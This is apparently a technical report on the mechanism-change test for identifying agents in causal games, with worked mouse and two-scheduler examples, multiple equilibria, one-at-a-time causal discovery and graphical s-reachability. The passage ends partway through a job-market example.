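# Multiple equilibria and the mechanism-change test for agency in groups of adapting AI systems

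## What the test asks, and why a group may have no single answer

The mechanism-change test is used to find out whether a system is an agent, meaning that it acts for the sake of what its actions bring about. The tester changes how the system's actions affect the world, lets the system adapt, and checks whether its policy (its settled way of choosing actions) changes in response. The idea comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper by a group mostly at the AI laboratory DeepMind. It defines agents as, roughly, systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world" differently. "Mechanism-change test" is this report's label for the experiment that definition implies, not the paper's own term.

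The test is fairly clear-cut for one system but less so for several systems that adapt to one another. After the world changes, such a group may have several stable combinations of policies, or none, and in either case there is no single response to look for.

People who analyse the safety of machine-learning systems often draw a diagram in which one component is the decision-maker, then use the diagram to work out what that component has an incentive to do. Kenton and colleagues object that the modeller usually just assumes which component is the decision-maker. If that assumption is wrong, the safety conclusion may be wrong too, so it would be better to identify the decision-maker by experiment.

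They open by contrasting a rock with a firm. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well. But nobody thinks the rock is there in order to stop the water, and it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit may also be doing the best thing available at a given moment, so performance alone doesn't distinguish the two. Unlike the rock, the firm will probably change what it does if its situation changes, for example by charging a different price when it learns that customers have become more sensitive to price. They also use this contrast to criticise an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and co-authors, which treats a system as an agent when an objective gives a short description of its behaviour. That definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent.

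### The mouse on the ice

In the standard worked example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go right or left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it.

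If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Going left succeeds with probability 0.30. If somebody then moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will go left once it finds out.

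The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so it is easy to see which changes matter. The first two rows below use the paper's parameters, and the last two apply the same formula to other settings.

| p (no slip) | q (cheese on right) | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
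| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

In the third row, the ice changes and the cheese doesn't. The mouse should still switch, because the floor now usually carries it the wrong way and it must aim away from the cheese. In the fourth row, the cheese has moved a good deal, from 0.9 to 0.6, but the best move is still to go right, so even a perfectly goal-directed mouse would show no change. A null result therefore counts against agency only if the change was large enough, and of the right kind, to alter what the system ought to do. One of Kenton and colleagues' conditions for detecting a decision is that someone must be able to make a change that alters the agent's optimal policy.

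When p or q is exactly 0.5, both moves are equally good, so even a single mouse has no unique best choice. To break such ties, the paper assumes that an agent ranks its possible rules in a fixed order and uses the first optimal one, so that it switches rules only when it has a reason to. This assumption does not solve the problem for groups.

### What counts as adapting

For the test to work, the mouse has to know that the cheese has moved. Researchers can tell a person about such a change, but with an animal or a learning algorithm they usually repeat the situation many times under the new conditions so that it learns from experience.

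By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before and make the room colder. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test together. Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Once training is over and the policy is frozen, it generally will not respond to a change in what its actions do. They count the training process as the agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

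To test a frozen policy, an experimenter changes the environment and observes what the policy does. Testing the training process also requires retraining after the change. The two experiments can give opposite results for what most people would call the same system.

"Frozen" is not always a clear description either. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, treats adaptation as a matter of degree and timescale. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking of creatures by how they adapt, which rises from evolution to experience, planning and learning from others. A species may grow thicker fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. The paper suggests that language models probably belong at the top level, because a user can teach them some things in the prompt. Such a model may therefore adapt to a change described in the prompt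 even though its weights stay fixed. Prompting is enough for some changes and some models, while others require retraining, so a report of a test needs to specify which was available.

### Graphs, games and equilibria

Some notation helps when running the test on more than one system. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The mouse's graph is a chain in which its choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes, and leaves the rest of the system to run as usual.

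Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, give the example of a state that may issue an explicit threat to deter an attacker. Strong armed forces make such a threat more likely, and they also discourage attack directly. Seeing the state issue a threat is therefore partly evidence of strength, but forcing it to issue one is not, so the chance of an attack may differ between the two cases.

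The mouse example needs a second layer of variables, called mechanism variables, each of which sets how an ordinary variable depends on its causes. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the plain-language account of the work, labels the mouse's three mechanisms "iciness", "cheese distribution" and "policy". The first two hold the numbers p and q. The third holds the mouse's decision rule, which is the probability that it picks each action given what it observes at that decision. An arrow from "cheese distribution" to "policy" means that the mouse's rule responds to where the cheese tends to be. The test looks for arrows of this kind, and a rock has none pointing at it.

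Changing a mechanism differs from interfering once with an ordinary variable. If a gust of wind blows the mouse to the left once, its position changes but its policy has no chance to adapt. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) stress in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* that with several agents, it matters whether each one chooses its policy before or after learning of an intervention, since only agents that know about it can respond. The mechanism-change test requires the agents to know about the intervention before they choose their policies.

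For several decision-makers, the corresponding diagram is a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID. It is a graph of chance variables, decisions and utilities, in which each decision and each utility belongs to a particular agent. The MAID includes probabilities for the chance and utility variables but leaves the decision rules open. A joint policy (the papers call this a "policy profile") supplies a rule for every decision of every agent, so that one can calculate the probability of any outcome and each agent's expected utility. If the arrows represent causes, so that one can also calculate the effects of interventions, the MAID is a causal game. Hammond, Fox and colleagues developed this framework and added the mechanism variables to it in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023).

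In game theory, a policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent higher expected utility while the other agents' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

Many games have more than one equilibrium. Vonk and colleagues turn their deterrence story into a small game in which a defender decides whether to carry out its threat and an adversary decides whether to attack, with a ruinous outcome if both do. The game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In one, the defender is ready to retaliate and the adversary holds back, and in the other, the adversary attacks and the defender backs down. A somewhat richer version, drawn as a MAID, has eight equilibria.

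### Two schedulers

The problem this creates for the test is easiest to see in a very small example. The one below is invented and has no counterpart in the papers above.

Two AI schedulers each send jobs to one of two servers, A or B. One scheduler's jobs depend on the other's, so work gets done only when both use the same server. The throughput is a if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they split. Each scheduler has its own reward, which equals the throughput, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. At first a = 2. Then server A slows down, and a drops to 0.5.

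| | Both on A | Both on B | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change (a = 2) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After the change (a = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

As a causal game, this example has two decisions, a throughput variable that depends on both, and two utilities, each equal to the throughput. The number a is part of the mechanism variable for throughput. Changing a is the kind of change the test calls for, and by assumption the schedulers know about the change.

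Take the situation before the change, with both on A. A scheduler that moves to B alone brings its own reward down from 2 to 0, so neither moves, and "both on A" is an equilibrium. With both on B, a scheduler that moves alone goes from 1 to 0. That is an equilibrium too, though a worse one. After the change the sums are different and the conclusion is the same: leaving A alone costs 0.5, leaving B alone costs 1, and nobody leaves. (There is also an equilibrium in which both schedulers randomise, before and after.)

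So "both on A" and "both on B" are equilibria throughout, and knowing that each scheduler plays a best response does not settle whether the pair moves. If the pair began on A, it might move to B, for a throughput of 1, and an onlooker would naturally say that it had adapted. It might also stay on A with a throughput of 0.5 and look as inert as the rock, although each scheduler would be doing as well as it could given what the other was doing. A pair that began on B might stay there, which is now the better equilibrium. But it might also end up on A, since the equilibrium conditions before and after the change do not determine which joint policy follows which. If it did move to A, its policy would have changed when the environment changed, as the test requires, and both schedulers would be worse off.

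A single controller in charge of both streams of jobs would leave no such doubt. It would send everything to A when a = 2 and everything to B when a = 0.5, for the same sort of reason that the mouse turns left. The two schedulers have the same goal as that controller and no conflict of interest, but the description of the game does not mention a way for them to move together. Real schedulers might have one, such as a message channel or a shared training run. Whether the pair moves then depends on whether they have one, so someone applying the test has to find out.

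### The assumption of a unique solution

It is possible to say exactly where the standard formalism and this example part company. Write x for the first scheduler's choice and y for the second's. So long as each choice is definite and a is greater than zero, the best response to A is A and the best response to B is B. The conditions for equilibrium are therefore

x = y and y = x.

These equations have two solutions. The number a does not appear in them, so changing a from one positive value to another does not add or remove a solution.

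This is a cycle in the graph of mechanisms, because each scheduler's rule depends on the other's. Kenton and colleagues allow such cycles. They note in their appendix that a cyclic model may have zero, one or many solutions, and then assume that the model has a unique solution, whether or not it is cyclic, and that this remains true under every intervention. They need this assumption to define a "potential response", the value that a variable takes once an intervention has replaced some of the equations. If the altered equations have two solutions, there are two candidates for that value, and the definition does not choose between them.

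They were aware of the issue. In discussing related work, they remark that zero, one or multiple solutions reflect the multiple equilibria of some games, and they cite White and Chalak's 2009 argument that responses are ill-defined when solutions are not unique. However, their mathematics covers only the case where the solution is unique. Their tie-breaking rule does not extend it to the schedulers, because that rule applies when an agent has two equally good options. At both equilibria, each scheduler has a strictly better option, which is to use whichever of A or B the other is using.

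Hammond and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, do without that assumption. In their framework, a rationality relation links each agent's circumstances to the decision rules it might choose, and it may allow more than one. A joint policy that satisfies all the relations at once is a rational outcome. The answer to a causal question is then a set of values, one for each rational outcome. In one of their examples, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm uses hiring software that has access only to the worker's education. The worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. The theory gives no reason to prefer one of these figures, but one can still ask what is true in every equilibrium, or in at least one.

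This treatment seems more honest, but it can leave the test without a verdict. Once a has fallen to 0.5, the possible results for where the jobs go are "both on A", "both on B" and the randomised case. We can therefore conclude only that the pair may or may not change its policy.

More recently, Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, made uniqueness an explicit condition. They count an intervention as well defined whenever each group of mutually dependent variables in the altered system has a unique solution. Their definition of a game includes a rule for selecting among equilibria, along with the players and their payoffs, but they point out that this rule is unnecessary when the solution is unique. They also give a condition that guarantees uniqueness, which is that mutual adjustment is a contraction. This means that each round of responses shrinks the distance between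 any two starting points by at least some fixed proportion. The schedulers do not meet this condition because each copies the other, which leaves that distance unchanged. When a system has several solutions, a modeller may choose one branch of solutions as the relevant one, given some regularity conditions, but must base that choice on something other than the best-response equations.

The discovery algorithm that Kenton and colleagues build on their definition changes one mechanism at a time, lets one other respond, and holds the rest fixed. If the second scheduler's rule is fixed, the first has an ordinary decision problem like the mouse's, with one best answer unless there is a tie. The lack of a single answer becomes a problem for the original test when both schedulers are free to respond and we want to know what the pair will do.

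## Testing each system while the others are held fixed

Kenton and colleagues call their one-at-a-time procedure leave-one-out causal discovery. To find out whether an arrow runs from a variable W to a variable V, the tester sets every variable except V to a chosen value and records how V is distributed. The tester then changes the value of W, keeps the other variables fixed and records V's distribution again. If the two distributions differ, there is an arrow. If they match, the tester has to try other values of W and the other variables, because V may respond to W only in some circumstances. The tester can rule out an arrow only after trying every combination.

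The proof that this procedure recovers the right graph takes one line, because the procedure does little more than apply the definition of a causal arrow. The procedure works the same way on mechanism variables as on ordinary ones, but mechanisms take longer to measure because one action doesn't reveal a decision rule. The tester has to let the system finish learning and then watch it over many rounds.

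Because the tester holds everything else fixed, the procedure finds only direct dependence. One of the paper's examples is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor takes the action the critic rates highest. If the tester changes what the actions do, the critic's best estimates change, so the critic gets an arrow from the environment. The actor gets no such arrow, because the highest-rated action stays the same while the tester holds the critic's estimates fixed. The actor does get an arrow from the critic, and if both were free to adapt, the change in the environment would affect the actor through the critic.

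### Terminal arrows

The mouse's policy depends on both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse only wants the cheese. To tell ends from means, Kenton and colleagues add two experiments in which the tester cuts a variable off from its effects by making the variables downstream ignore it. For example, the tester could hand out cheese by coin toss, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The system has to know about the cut, so the tester makes it at the level of mechanisms.

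One experiment cuts off the effects of the suspected goal. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse's policy stops responding to how slippery the floor is, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no downstream effects in the diagram to cut, and the policy still responds to where the cheese tends to be.

The other experiment cuts off the effects of the suspected decision. If the mouse's choice no longer moves it, the mouse has no reason to alter that choice when the cheese moves, so its rule should stay the same. If the rule still changes, the change must have some other cause. Kenton and colleagues describe a content recommender scored on predicted clicks. If engineers fit the prediction formula to past user data, the formula will change whenever people start reacting differently to recommendations. But nothing lies downstream of the predicted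 clicks in the diagram, so the formula isn't changing for the sake of its effects and doesn't count as a decision.

An arrow is terminal if it remains when the tester cuts off the goal's effects but disappears when the tester cuts off the decision's effects. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism sends one. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent, so two systems that share a single utility variable count as one agent.

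The labels also depend on which variables the tester includes. An example in the paper's appendix has three: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only correctness makes the thermometer the utility.

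Ryan Carey raised a more basic difficulty in a comment on the summary that Kenton and colleagues posted online. Before running the procedure on a physical system, a tester has to know which parts of it count as policies, including, for example, whether a spinal reflex does. Carey concluded that the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that a repeated game gives a natural division between mechanisms and ordinary variables, and that the main value of the work is conceptual. That seems a fair defence of the definition, but a tester still has to do much of the work of identifying the policies in a physical system.

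### Five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels everything correctly under five assumptions. In plain words:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions affect its own utilities, and these links join all of that agent's decisions and utilities to one another but not to any other agent's.
2. Whatever the tester changes, every agent plays a best response in every situation it could face (formally, a subgame perfect equilibrium).
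3. Each agent breaks ties between equally good decision rules by a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that adapt for the sake of their effects.
5. The tester can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The assumption about best responses guarantees that the test will detect a real decision. The proof picks a path from the decision to a utility and rewires it so that the utility copies the choice, giving 1 if the agent picks 1 and 0 if it picks 0. The agent therefore picks 1. When the tester inverts the last link, the agent switches to 0, and that switch produces the arrow. A system that has learned badly, or hasn't understood the change, may keep picking 1, and the tester will then miss the decision. The assumption also rules out responses to things that make no difference to a system's utility, which the tester could otherwise mislabel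 as its goals.

The cutting experiments depend on a fixed order for breaking ties. Once the tester cuts the mouse's choice off from its effects, left and right are equally good. A mouse that always goes right in a tie will go right wherever the cheese is, so the arrow from the cheese will vanish, as it should. The arrow will also vanish for a mouse that always tosses a fair coin, since its rule stays at 50/50. But if ties go whichever way training happens to push them, the mouse may go right under one cheese distribution and left under another. The tester would then see a response that survived the cut, remove the terminal label and wrongly conclude that the mouse was not making a decision. Even before any cutting, arbitrary tie-breaking can create false arrows from things that don't matter to the mouse.

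Kenton and colleagues call these "unmotivated switches", and real learning systems make them. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a handful of training updates changed the preferred action in a large fraction of situations for deep reinforcement learning systems of the kind that play Atari games. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how training on one batch of situations can unexpectedly alter a network's outputs for situations outside the batch. A retrained policy may therefore differ from the old one even if nobody has changed the environment.

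Language models can do something similar without any retraining. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models each play ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against themselves. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The experimenters multiplied every penalty by the same constant, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes the units but not the best responses, yet cooperation rates moved substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. Han and colleagues note that, in theory, behavior should stay the same only if the players care about nothing except the stated penalties, and the crime story and persona in the prompt may have brought in other considerations. Even so, a tester who assumed the penalties were the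 whole utility would have drawn a false arrow.

By contrast, multiplying the payoffs by 3 or by 10 had no qualitative effect in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), where models played prisoner's dilemmas after receiving a score for their similarity to the other player. But raising the benefit that a cooperator brings to the other player led the models to start cooperating at lower similarity scores. The difference from Han and colleagues' result may be due to the narrower range of multipliers or to the set-up.

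It would be sensible to run two controls alongside any real test, one that retrains the system with nothing changed and one that rescales all the payoffs together. For the schedulers, throughputs of 2 and 1 could become 20 and 10. If the system switches about as often under the controls as it does when server A slows down, the switch after the slowdown is weak evidence of agency.

### The schedulers, one at a time

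Suppose the tester fixes the second scheduler at a rule that picks A with probability r and B otherwise. The first scheduler then earns ra on average by choosing A, and 1 − r by choosing B. So A is the better choice when

ra > 1 − r, which is the same as r > 1/(1 + a).

The slowdown lowers a from 2 to 0.5, which raises the threshold from 1/3 to 2/3. The first scheduler has a reason to switch only if r lies between these two thresholds.

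| Second scheduler picks A with probability | Best choice when a = 2 | Best choice when a = 0.5 | Does the first scheduler switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always B) | B | B | no |
| 0.25 | B | B | no |
| 0.5 | A | B | yes |
| 0.75 | A | A | no |
| 1 (always A) | A | A | no |

If the second scheduler is fixed at choosing A and B with equal probability, the first expects a/2 from A and 1/2 from B, so its best choice is A when a is above 1 and B when a is below 1. The tester sees the switch and draws an arrow from the throughput mechanism to the first scheduler's rule. If the second scheduler is fixed at A, the first earns a by choosing A and nothing by choosing B. It chooses A in both environments, so the tester sees no response to the change in a.

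A tester is quite likely to choose a value of r that hides the arrow. If the pair has settled on A, the obvious way to hold the second scheduler fixed is to freeze it as it is, which means r = 1. The first scheduler then stays on A when a changes, and the tester misses the arrow. A bigger change in a would widen the range of r that reveals it. If a fell from 100 to 0.01, for example, any r between about 0.01 and 0.99 would work. But for positive values of a, the range never includes 0 or 1. A tester who can only use partners that always make the same choice needs a different sort of change, such as rewiring the servers so that work gets done only when the schedulers choose differently. The first scheduler would then leave A even with its partner fixed there. The fifth assumption lets the tester make this change, but in practice the owner of the servers may not allow it.

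The remaining arrows are easier to find. With a held at 2, moving the second scheduler from "always A" to "always B" makes the first switch too, so each scheduler's rule gets an arrow from the other's. The terminal arrow into each rule comes from that scheduler's own reward. The arrows from the other scheduler's rule and from throughput are not terminal. The test therefore correctly gives two decisions, two utilities and two agents.

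Testing each scheduler with its partner fixed gives a definite verdict for each, but the two verdicts don't settle what the pair does when both are free to change. Against a partner fixed at 50/50, each scheduler moves to B when server A slows down. In a pair that has settled on A, however, neither partner is at 50/50, so the last row applies to both schedulers, and in that row neither moves. That result holds only if the partner stays on A, which isn't guaranteed when both are free.

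Treating the pair as one large system and holding everything outside it fixed would not help either. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) defines a direct cause in the leave-one-out way, but shows that in cyclic models this definition can fail if the affected variable has a "self-loop", meaning roughly that it depends on its own value. Kenton and colleagues exclude self-loops from their models, but the schedulers' joint policy, treated as a single variable, would have one, because "both on A" and "both on B" would each sustain itself even with the servers and everything else fixed.

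Solo and joint results can differ widely. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of the persona in language models' prompts, then measured the effect both against fixed opponents and when pairs of models played each other. Because they changed only the wording, this was not a mechanism-change test, but it does compare solo and joint results. The game was again a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and the fixed opponents followed four simple rules, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's last move. For GPT-5.2, the new wording shifted the cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against the fixed opponents and by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. The shift was also larger in pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but about 9 points smaller in pairs for DeepSeek-v3.2. So the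 effect of a change isn't reliably larger in groups than in models tested alone.

Holding the others fixed can also hide an agent completely. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which one agent's choice affects its own utility only through a second agent, which adapts its policy to the first agent's policy. If the first agent understood this, it could choose its policy with the second's reaction in mind, as a firm might set prices to influence a rival's. Because the procedure fixes the second agent's policy, it removes this influence and classifies the first agent's decision as a chance variable. The theorem still holds because its assumptions exclude such cases. But in groups of adapting AI systems, this kind of influence may be one of the things a tester most wants to find.

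### Freezing the others in practice

With trained systems, the tester freezes every policy but one and retrains that one in the changed environment. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that when several systems learn at once, one system's expected reward can change even if its own policy and the environment stay the same. If the others kept learning, the tester could not tell whether the retrained system was responding to the changed environment or to the other systems.

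Researchers who build game-playing systems already run a similar test for a different purpose. They freeze a system and train a new opponent against it to see how badly it can lose. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a three-player version for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, in which one learner trained against two frozen copies of an AI player called Solly. The experimenters trained a separate learner for each seat in case position mattered. A group test may also need to treat each position separately, since systems with identical code can face different problems depending on their position in the group.

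This work also shows how a null result can mislead. In the strategy game Diplomacy, when all players but one have fixed policies, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent problem. But *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) warns that the game is too complex for training to find an exact best response, so a trained opponent's winnings are only a lower bound on what a perfect one could win. Similarly, in the mechanism-change test, a system that doesn't switch after retraining may have needed more training. The tester can check by measuring how much better the system could have done by switching. If the gain was large and the system had ample time to find it, the null result is stronger evidence.

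Freezing a language model's weights is not enough to hold it fixed, because it can still learn from the prompt, as MacDermott and colleagues noted. If the slowdown is described in a partner's prompt or shows up in its record of past rounds, the partner may adapt along with the system under test. To prevent this, the tester has to withhold information about the slowdown and clear the partner's memory between runs, or replace the partner with a simple program, as Ye and colleagues did. The program can still react to moves within a game, as long as its rule for reacting stays the same.

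### The cost, and which settings to try

In reply to a reader's question, Kenton estimated that the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. The number of possible arrows does grow at about that rate, but each possible arrow may need testing under many settings of everything else. In a system with ten mechanisms, each with three possible settings, testing one policy exhaustively means trying every combination of the other nine, which takes 3⁹, or 19,683, retraining runs. The tester can stop looking for a particular arrow as soon as it appears, so showing that there is no arrow takes the most runs.

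Better experimental designs can greatly reduce this work, but feedback limits how much. *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* (Mokhtarian, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2022) considers groups of variables that all affect one another, directly or through others. It proves that a group of c variables requires at least c experiments in the worst case, and that at least one experiment must intervene on c − 1 or more variables at once. In a graph without cycles, intervening on one variable at a time is sufficient. An "experiment" here means randomising a set of variables and observing the whole resulting distribution, so it may involve many runs. The result assumes that the equations always have a unique solution, which is not true of the schedulers. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) counts only a handful of papers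 on designing experiments for cyclic graphs.

In practice, a tester will try only a small share of the possible settings, so it matters which ones. An algorithm in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) suggests a way to choose them. It starts from two interventions under which different choices are best, mixes them in random proportions and estimates the proportion at which the system changes its choice. For the schedulers, the tester could mix "the second scheduler always picks A" with "the second scheduler always picks B". Testing with either partner alone reveals nothing. With the mixture, the first scheduler changes its choice at r = 1/3 before the slowdown and at r = 2/3 after it, which shows that its rule depends on a.

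## Reading from the graph which policies depend on which

A complete experimental search for arrows can take thousands of retraining runs. A tester who can draw the group as a causal game can first rule out some arrows on paper, because the layout of the diagram limits which decision rules can matter to which others.

The method comes from Koller and Milch's *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2003) and rests on their concept of strategic relevance. A decision D′ is strategically relevant to a decision D if whoever takes D needs to know the rule at D′ to find the best rule for D. More exactly, D′ is relevant to D if there are two joint policies that differ only in the rule at D′, and some rule at D is optimal alongside one of them but not the other.

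An earlier version under the same title, Koller and Milch (2001), has an example about two neighbours, Alice and Bob. A tree in Bob's yard blocks Alice's view of the ocean, and she is considering poisoning it. Bob can't tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build a patio, knowing whether the doctor came. Poisoning is worth more to Alice if Bob tends to ignore sick trees, so Bob's rule is relevant to her decision to poison. Her poisoning rule is not relevant to his decision, because once he can see that the tree is sick, its chance of surviving doesn't depend on how it got sick.

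### Open and blocked paths

To read relevance from a diagram, we need to know when learning about one variable gives us information about another. The standard criterion is d-separation. We trace every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether something blocks it. This depends on how the arrows meet at each variable W on the path.

- In a chain, X → W → Z, information flows until we know W. Once we know where the mouse ended up, its choice tells us nothing more about whether it found the cheese.
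- In a fork, X ← W → Z, information also flows until we know W. If a power cut can stop two servers, finding one of them stopped is evidence about the other, unless we already know whether the power failed.
- In a collider, X → W ← Z, the path is blocked until we learn W or something downstream of W.

Colliders are the least intuitive of these. Suppose a job fails if the network is down or the disk is full, each of which happens 10% of the time, independently of the other. The job then fails 19% of the time. When we see a failure, the probability that the disk is full rises from 0.10 to 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53. If we then learn that the network was down, that explains the failure, and the probability that the disk is full falls back to 0.10. Learning a common effect opens a path between its causes, so the state of the network and the state of the disk are dependent among failed jobs, even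 though they are independent overall.

If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are independent given what we know, whatever the probabilities in the model.

### The s-reachability procedure

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the mechanism of some variable V can matter to an agent's rule at decision D. Koller and Milch's procedure, called s-reachability, has four steps:

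1. Add a new parent to V, to stand for V's mechanism.
2. Treat D, and everything the agent observes when it takes D, as known.
3. Pick out the agent's utilities that lie downstream of D.
4. Look for an open path from the new parent to any of those utilities. If there is one, V is s-reachable from D.

When the agent acts, it compares its options by the utility it expects from each, given what it has observed. It can ignore utilities that its choice doesn't affect. If no open path leads from V's mechanism to the remaining utilities, changing the mechanism doesn't change any of those comparisons, so the best rule stays the same.

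For the two schedulers, let D be the first scheduler's decision and V the second's. The path runs from the new parent to the second scheduler's choice, throughput, and then the first scheduler's reward. This path is open because it is a chain and the first scheduler observes nothing on it. The same holds with the roles swapped, so each scheduler's decision rule is relevant to the other's. The relevance graph has an arrow from each mechanism to every decision rule it can matter to, so here it contains a cycle.

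If the second scheduler can see where the first has sent its jobs before making its own choice, that observation blocks the path from the first scheduler's rule to the second's reward. The second scheduler therefore doesn't need to know the first one's rule. The only arrow left between the two rules runs from the second scheduler's to the first's, so the cycle is gone.

The rule behind a move can still matter to a player who has seen the move, as a card game in the 2001 paper shows. One player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. The other sees the bet but not the card, then decides whether to bet too. Both payoffs depend on the card. The bet is a common effect of the card and the first player's rule, so seeing it opens a path between them. A bet is evidence of a good card if the first player bets only on good cards, but not if they bet on every card.

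Koller and Milch prove that the criterion is sound, meaning that a decision that is not s-reachable is not relevant, whatever the payoffs and probabilities. An s-reachable decision is relevant in at least one game with the same diagram, but not necessarily in the game at hand. The second scheduler gives an example once it can see its partner's choice. The procedure draws an arrow from the throughput mechanism to the scheduler's rule, yet the best rule is to copy its partner for every positive value of a. The arrow is there because the same diagram also covers servers that do work only when the schedulers split up, where the best rule is to do the opposite of its partner.

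### How the graph relates to the experiment

The earlier experiment and this procedure should find the same arrows. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their five assumptions, one-at-a-time testing draws an arrow into a decision rule exactly when the variable at the other end is s-reachable from that decision. That variable can be a chance variable, a utility or another decision. The diagram also shows which arrows are terminal. They are the ones from any of the agent's own utilities that the decision can affect by a route that avoids the agent's other utilities.

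The proof relies mainly on two assumptions, that the agent breaks ties in a fixed order and that the tester can rewire any variable. If a variable is not s-reachable, changing its mechanism leaves the agent with the same optimisation problem, and the fixed order ensures that it picks the same solution. If the variable is s-reachable, some game with that diagram would reveal the dependence, and the tester can create that game. Real testers have less freedom. One who can only speed up or slow down a server will probably find fewer arrows than the diagram allows, which doesn't prove that the diagram is wrong. Finding an arrow that the diagram rules out is much more informative, because it means that the diagram is wrong or that one of the assumptions has failed.

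To draw the diagram, the tester must already assume an answer to what the test is supposed to establish, so the graph is best used as a prediction. The tester draws the game that seems right, derives the arrows, and uses the available retraining runs to check the arrows that would distinguish this game from the plausible alternatives.

The prediction also assumes that only decision rules adapt. The recommender scored on predicted clicks breaks this assumption if engineers fit its click formula to past data. Users' reactions then affect the recommender's policy through the formula. The prediction misses this effect because the game diagram has no path from users' changed opinions to the recommender's utility. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of graphical analysis is reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows.

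The direction of the arrows varies between papers, so readers comparing them need to check it. In this report, an arrow goes from a mechanism to the rule that depends on it, as in Koller and Milch's 2003 paper. Their 2001 version has the arrows the other way round, and so does *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021).

### The job market

The game of the worker and the hiring software contains the same kind of cycle as the card game. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university, and the firm's software then decides whether to offer a job, with access to the worker's education but not their temperament. Hammond and colleagues give the worker 5 for getting a job and subtract 1 if a hard worker goes to university, or 2 if a lazy one does. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker,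 −2 for hiring a lazy one and −1 for turning a hard worker away. In each cell below, the worker's payoff comes first.

| | Hired | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The firm's rule matters to the worker because a degree is worth getting only if it raises the chance of a job by more than 20 percentage points for a hard worker, or more than 40 for a lazy one.

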